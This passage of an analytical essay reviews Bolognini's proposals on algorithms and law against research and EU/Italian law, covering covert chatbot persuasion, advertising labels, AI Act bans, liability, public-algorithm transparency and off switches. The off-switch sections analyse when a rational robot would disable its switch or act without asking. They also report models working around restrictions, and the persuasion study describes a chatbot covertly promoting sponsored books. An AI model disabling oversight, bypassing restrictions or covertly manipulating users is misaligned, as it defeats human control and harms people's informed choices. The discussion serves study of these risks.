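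The evidence on shopping is much more favourable to Bolognini's case. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, after secretly marking a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% when they used a chatbot instructed to promote those titles. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, the figure fell to 40.7%, still nearly double that for the search page, and few people could say which books it had favoured.

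So hiding the intent reduced the seller's influence but left much of it. The readers had little at stake, since the book was free and most of them took a dollar instead when given the choice. Buying a sports car is a bigger decision, but most purchases are closer to the e-book, and people with no firm view of what they want seem quite easy to influence without their noticing. On this evidence, Bolognini was right to worry about hidden selling, though he was probably wrong about why it works.

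He also imagined that connected objects would supply the data for tailoring, which is now technically possible. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a chatbot that argued with people in virtual reality while a headset measured their heart rate and pupil size. The experimenters told participants about the measurements only halfway through. The experiment had 24 participants, too few to show much about how persuasive this method is.

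### Shields, warnings and labels

Bolognini (2018) sets out three defences in *Challenges of the Internet Of Things*, slides for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Two of the defences also appear in the title of the pamphlet's sixth chapter.

"3D privacy" means physical protection against sensors. Bolognini's examples include visors, a scarf that spoils paparazzi photographs, privacy screens and a "personal antiradar". The reasoning is better than the gadgets. Data protection law assumes that a person uses a service and can read a notice or refuse consent, but a guest in a house full of microphones has agreed to nothing and may not know they are there. However, physical protection requires the guest to buy and wear the equipment, and a 1975 Italian law against making oneself hard to recognise in public without good reason could complicate its use. Biometric passwords,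 another of his examples, still require people to give their fingerprints or faces to a sensor.

"Crowd-privacy" means that users pool what they know to check connected products, warn one another and organise their defence, with the help of certification schemes. Bolognini cites Privacy Flag, an EU-funded project that built tools for this. Crowd-privacy suits ordinary people better than 3D privacy does, because one competent user can warn thousands of others. But it works only if someone can detect the problem from outside, and X and Y would have to compare screens to discover that they had seen different advertisements.

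Bolognini's most promising idea is a label for online advertisements. Like the ingredients list on food packaging, it would disclose what data processing lay behind an advertisement and why a particular person was seeing it. He suggested a code of conduct under the GDPR and an add-on to display the label. A year later, in *Building Trust in a Connected World*, Bolognini (2019) extended the idea from advertisements to targeted content in general.

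Both sets of slides also list a "digital subconscious" among the risks to people who don't know what objects do with their data. Bolognini does not define the phrase there, though it also appears in the title of the pamphlet's fifth chapter. The seventh chapter's title treats data as money, which fits his remark in chapter 4 that data is a bargaining tool in business.

The EU has since made a version of his label compulsory. Article 26 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to identify advertisements as such and show on whose behalf they appear and who paid for them. Platforms must also let users find out the main parameters that determined who would see an advertisement and, where possible, how to change them. This goes further than a code of conduct, which companies can decline to join. But the parameters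 concern who receives the advertisement. X and Y could each learn that they saw the car advertisement because they like cars, without learning that the advertiser had picked its tone to suit them.

A label may do little to protect anyone. In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned some shoppers that the chatbot would promote certain titles and marked those titles "Sponsored". Of these shoppers, 55.5% still chose one, a drop too small to be statistically significant. Unlike Bolognini's proposed label, theirs did not explain any targeting. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue people out of conspiracy theories, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them also did not detectably weaken its effect. Labels may do more good by giving regulators and journalists something to check.

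### The bans in the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden uses of AI, contains the EU's most direct answer to digital circumvention. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if this appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation.

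The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, adding two prohibitions to Article 5. They cover AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The bans on manipulation remain in force.

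The sports-car advertisement would almost certainly be legal. Its gruff or gentle tone hardly prevents an informed decision, buying a car is not in itself a significant harm, and the Act's preamble says that ordinary lawful advertising is not harmful manipulation. It might be illegal for the system to work out that X was deep in debt and use that to sell him a loan he could not repay. Bolognini wanted to protect a person's judgment even when the person comes to no measurable harm, which Article 5 does not do.

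Bolognini warned in chapter 4 that profiling is most dangerous when combined with biometric cataloguing, and EU law has done more about this danger. Article 5 of the AI Act also forbids systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to deduce a person's race, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, with some exceptions for law enforcement. Article 26 of the Digital Services Act bars platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with the sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR. It uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which had astonished Bolognini.

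## Human law over machines: accountability, public algorithms and the off switch

Bolognini's simplest example of an algorithm with power over people, in chapter 3, is a front door that will not open. A person can break an ordinary law and argue about it afterwards, but cannot disobey a locked door. Bolognini thinks Max Weber's definition of the state as the holder of a monopoly on legitimate physical force is obsolete once software can make physical things happen. He also borrows the phrase "auto-installing rules" from the Turin criminal lawyer Carlo Blengino.

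Weber's definition applies fairly well to a locked door. Locks have always enforced somebody's rule. A landlord may lock a gate because the state allows it, and a court can order him to open it. But with a connected lock, whoever runs the software can change the rule remotely, for one person and without notice, and the person outside may never learn who changed it.

### Who answers for the insulin pump

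Bolognini is impatient with debates about liability, including those of a "zoological" school that would treat the owner of a self-driving car like the owner of a pet. A few pages later, though, he tells public authorities to try fining an object, and says it is an illusion that there will always be a human owner to hold responsible.

EU law now has a fairly good answer to Bolognini's insulin case. The 2024 Product Liability Directive, which replaces a law from 1985, covers software as well as physical goods. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*. The dead patient's family could sue the pump's manufacturer for a defect without having to find out which engineer made the mistake or prove that anyone was careless. If a separate company supplied faulty software, they could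 sue that company too and recover the whole sum from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable, and the directive names other firms to hold liable if there is no importer.

The family would still have to show a defect and a link to the death, which is hard with complicated software, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court must also presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely. In judging whether the pump was defective, the court considers any ability to keep learning after sale, so a manufacturer can't simply blame what the pump learned.

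However, the directive compensates only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. It gives nothing to a householder locked out for the night or a taxpayer whom software wrongly flags as a cheat. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove in national courts that someone's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025) discusses the effect on claimants. Bolognini's complaint about untraceable liability is therefore much weaker where a machine injures someone, but it is still reasonable where a machine refuses someone a benefit or puts them on a list, which are the cases he cared about more.

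### Companies and employers without people

Bolognini next imagines founders who set up a company or a political party before a notary and write into its statute that an attached algorithm will make every later decision. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern had already argued that some US company law allows something close to this, because a founder can bind a company to follow software and then leave it with no members. In 2021 Wyoming let certain companies register as "algorithmically managed", on condition that people could still update the software. Such a company still has a registered address and assets that a court can seize, but the harder problem is that it has nobody inside it who can feel shame or go to prison.

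Bolognini also expects algorithms to replace employers more than employees. This is part of his answer to the radicals who called him a Neo-Luddite. He is willing to see robots as a chance to improve work, but he worries about staff who must assert their rights and take their union demands to an automated boss that monitors them by default and without their noticing.

Delivery riders soon had bosses of roughly this kind. Software took over the manager's job of ranking people and handing out shifts, but the employer was still a company that workers could sue. In December 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's ranking system discriminated against riders who wanted to strike, because it penalised late cancellations whatever the reason. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work goes further and requires a human to take any decision to suspend or dismiss a platform worker. Member states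 had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Bolognini foresaw where the conflict would arise but was too pessimistic about unions' ability to win it.

### The rule of human law

Under the ordinary rule of law, nobody is above the law, not even a king. Bolognini's "rule of human law" extends this principle to machines. He writes that people, having got rid of the Sun King, should not build robotic ones.

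In chapter 4, Bolognini calls for constitutional rules, backed by tighter treaties, to make public algorithms transparent and accountable when they process personal data or take decisions that significantly affect people. He finds it odd that Italy's constitution protects the home and private correspondence in detail but has no clear rule on this. In chapter 9, he adds that no algorithm should ever generate public law and that every robot and AI system should have an on/off button that only humans control. Each must also have at least one human "super-admin", the administrator with final power over the system, and never an artificial one. The super-admin is subject to human law.

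It is unclear how Bolognini's ban on machine-made public law should apply when a machine drafts a law and humans pass it. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters. The councillor who had proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written the text. Taken literally, the ban forbids this, but Bolognini's reason for it is that somebody must answer for the law, and the councillors who voted for the ordinance can. Human authorship doesn't guarantee good law either, since people wrote the laws of the Nazi regime. It seems better to forbid laws that take effect without a human vote, and to require politicians to read what they pass.

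### The ministry's transfer software

Bolognini cites a 2017 ruling against an Italian ministry's secret algorithm as a sign that courts were beginning to act. He says the ministry had used the algorithm in a nationwide competitive exam to recruit staff. He almost certainly means judgment 3769 of the regional administrative court for Lazio, published on 22 March 2017, but that case concerned teachers moving between provinces. In 2019, after the book came out, the same court issued a ruling that does fit his description. It granted access to the source code behind the written tests for choosing headteachers, as La Nuova Procedura Civile's *Sì al diritto di accesso all'algoritmo di calcolo del software* (2019) reports.

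The 2017 case supports Bolognini better than his summary of it does. The teachers' union Gilda had asked the education ministry for the algorithm that assigned teachers to new posts for 2016–17. The ministry provided a memorandum describing the program but withheld the source code, arguing that it was not an administrative document and was protected as intellectual property. TAR Lazio (2017) rejected both arguments. The judges reasoned that the software was in substance the administrative procedure, because it alone determined where each teacher went. In their view, a ministry could not reduce people's right of access by choosing a new tool, and it did not matter that a private contractor had written the program.

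Gilda, the union that had sued the ministry, then had engineers from two Rome universities read the code. According to Molise Tabloid, they called it confused, redundant and full of gaps, and said that it handled input data badly and used two programming languages, one of them from the "prehistory" of computing. The assessment is not neutral, since Gilda commissioned it. But if it is even roughly right, the case for transparency is stronger than if a machine had acted unpredictably, because people's poor work caused the chaos in the transfers and others could find the faults once they were allowed to look.

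Teachers also challenged the transfers themselves. In a 2019 case before Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, they complained that the algorithm had sent them to distant provinces although the provinces they had asked for had free posts. The lower court had by then taken a position close to Bolognini's, that software could never fully replace an official's own inquiry. The Consiglio di Stato, by contrast, accepted that authorities may use algorithms, even for decisions that involve discretion, but ruled against the ministry because nobody could establish how this one had worked. Its judgment sets three conditions: people must be able to know and understand the algorithm, a human must be able to check and overturn its decision, and it must not discriminate. In 2023 the government, using powers delegated by parliament, wrote similar conditions into a new public procurement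 code.

Italian judges thus achieved much of what Bolognini wanted without a new constitutional article. Constitutional lawyers were also asking for more. Simoncini (2019), in *L'algoritmo incostituzionale*, compares predictive algorithms with the oracle at Delphi, which was always right and never gave reasons. He calls for "precautionary constitutionalism", meaning that designers should build protection for basic rights into the technology from the start. Donadoni (2025), in *Diritto e tendenze anti-antropocentriche (e anti-umanistiche) dell'AI*, lists wider constitutional guarantees among lawyers' most common demands when they discuss AI. An article in the constitution would still add protection, because a parliamentary majority can quickly repeal a procurement code.

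### Decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Bolognini credits this rule and its 1995 predecessor with keeping Europe free of robot judges, but says it is not enough because the protection does not apply in many areas of public power, including tax inspections, policing, national security and defence.

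The exceptions are wide. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for public bodies. *Considerazioni sul procedimento di reclutamento algoritmico*, an article on public recruitment, points out that a law providing for an automated procedure is enough to permit it, so a government with a majority can write its own exception. The same article adds that access to source code does not by itself amount to transparency; most teachers could not have read the ministry's program.

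The word "solely" seemed to leave another gap, since a company could have a clerk approve whatever the computer proposed. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse a loan. The court held that producing the score already counts as an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. In February 2025 it ruled on the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a phone contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. These rulings give individuals much more than the text alone did, but they don't affect the public powers Bolognini lists as exempt.

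Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, comes closer to his principle. Public bodies may use AI only to support their decisions, and the official remains solely responsible for them. Only judges may decide how to interpret the law and assess the facts and evidence. Employers must tell workers when they use AI. But it is an ordinary law, and it exempts national security and defence, among the areas where Bolognini thought people were least protected.

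### The doll in the woods

Bolognini traces his demand for an off switch to a family dinner in the hills near Bologna. His youngest daughter had an internet-connected doll called Matteo, which imitated the needs of a newborn and began to scream at the table. Nobody could stop it because it had no off button and its battery was sealed inside its body. After about ten minutes he carried it into the woods behind the house, out of earshot, and found it there the next morning with a flat battery. He admits that the doll was not intelligent, but the evening convinced him that people should never give up the role of super-admin.

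The story supports a slightly different rule from the one Bolognini draws. The people who designed the doll had full power over it and chose to leave out the button. If the manufacturer could silence every doll from its head office, that would satisfy the demand for a human super-admin, but the family still couldn't stop the screams themselves. They needed a control within their own reach. Bolognini doesn't say whether the super-admin should be the maker, the owner or the person the machine affects. With a connected door lock, these may be three different people with opposed interests.

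A plain on/off button is also the wrong control for some machines. Switching off an insulin pump can kill a patient, just as a double dose can. Article 14 of the AI Act handles this better. As amended in July 2026, it requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure (European Commission, *Article 14*).

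Article 14 covers far less than Bolognini asked for. It applies only to high-risk systems, which the Commission once estimated at 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market, and it would almost certainly not have covered Matteo. It is also not yet in effect. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, education and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which would probably include the insulin pump.

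### Why a machine might leave the switch alone

An off switch helps only if the machine lets people press it, and Omohundro's chess robot has good reason not to. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine has an incentive to leave its off switch working. In their model, a robot considering an action aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

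Suppose the robot estimates that the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human stops the action only in the bad case, the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Waiting adds 4 because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacked, so the robot has a reason to wait even without fear of its owner or respect for the law.

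A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting for the human, because it gets 10 either way. If it also thinks there is a 5% chance that the human will stop it by mistake, waiting is worth only 9.5, so it does better to disable the switch. This is awkward for Bolognini, who associates danger with machines that waver and safety with machines that are rational, because in this game a rational machine is safe only while it is unsure what people want.

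The human must also be fairly competent. If the human in the first example makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, which falls below 4 once the human is wrong more than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. "Controlled only by humans" is therefore too loose a rule. Designers can't solve the problem by making machines as uncertain as possible about what people want either, since such machines would be of little use.

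The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, while the AI assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. Old code fails on the new system (−1), and new code crashes the old system (−5). Matching code is worth +3 on the old system and +5 on the new one. If all four combinations are equally likely, an assistant that always asks permission earns 1 on average, while one that runs old code without asking and asks only about new code earns 1.75. So even a helpful assistant with a perfectly rational owner does better by sometimes acting without permission. If the assistant can pass on everything it knows,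 it can safely leave the decision to the person. A super-admin therefore needs information as well as a switch. Giving the person only some of that information does not reliably help, because Garber and colleagues found cases where a better-informed human made the AI defer less.

These are models of ideal agents, and nobody knows how to give a real system exactly the right amount of doubt. But the problem they describe has now appeared in real systems. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

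### Overseers who agree with the machine

A person may not use the off switch even when it works and the machine doesn't interfere. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite evidence of it from medicine, the military, recruitment and public administration, and note that researchers had documented it in aviation long before modern AI.

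In 2023, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. All of them were free to overrule the machine, the power Bolognini wants people to keep.

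In the off-switch example, waiting is worth 4 if the overseer approves everything, the same as with no overseer. It is worth 6 if the overseer catches half the bad cases and never stops a good one. With these numbers, the super-admin's added value depends entirely on how often that person notices something wrong. A law can require the post much more easily than it can require the person in it to notice problems.

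Article 14 mentions automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first EU legal rule to name a cognitive bias. But it requires only that the company supplying the system enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. The bias shows up later, in the hospital or office that uses the system, where workload and training also matter. It is also hard to prove in a particular case, because often nobody knows what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold both the supplier and the user of a system accountable. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one of those standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.
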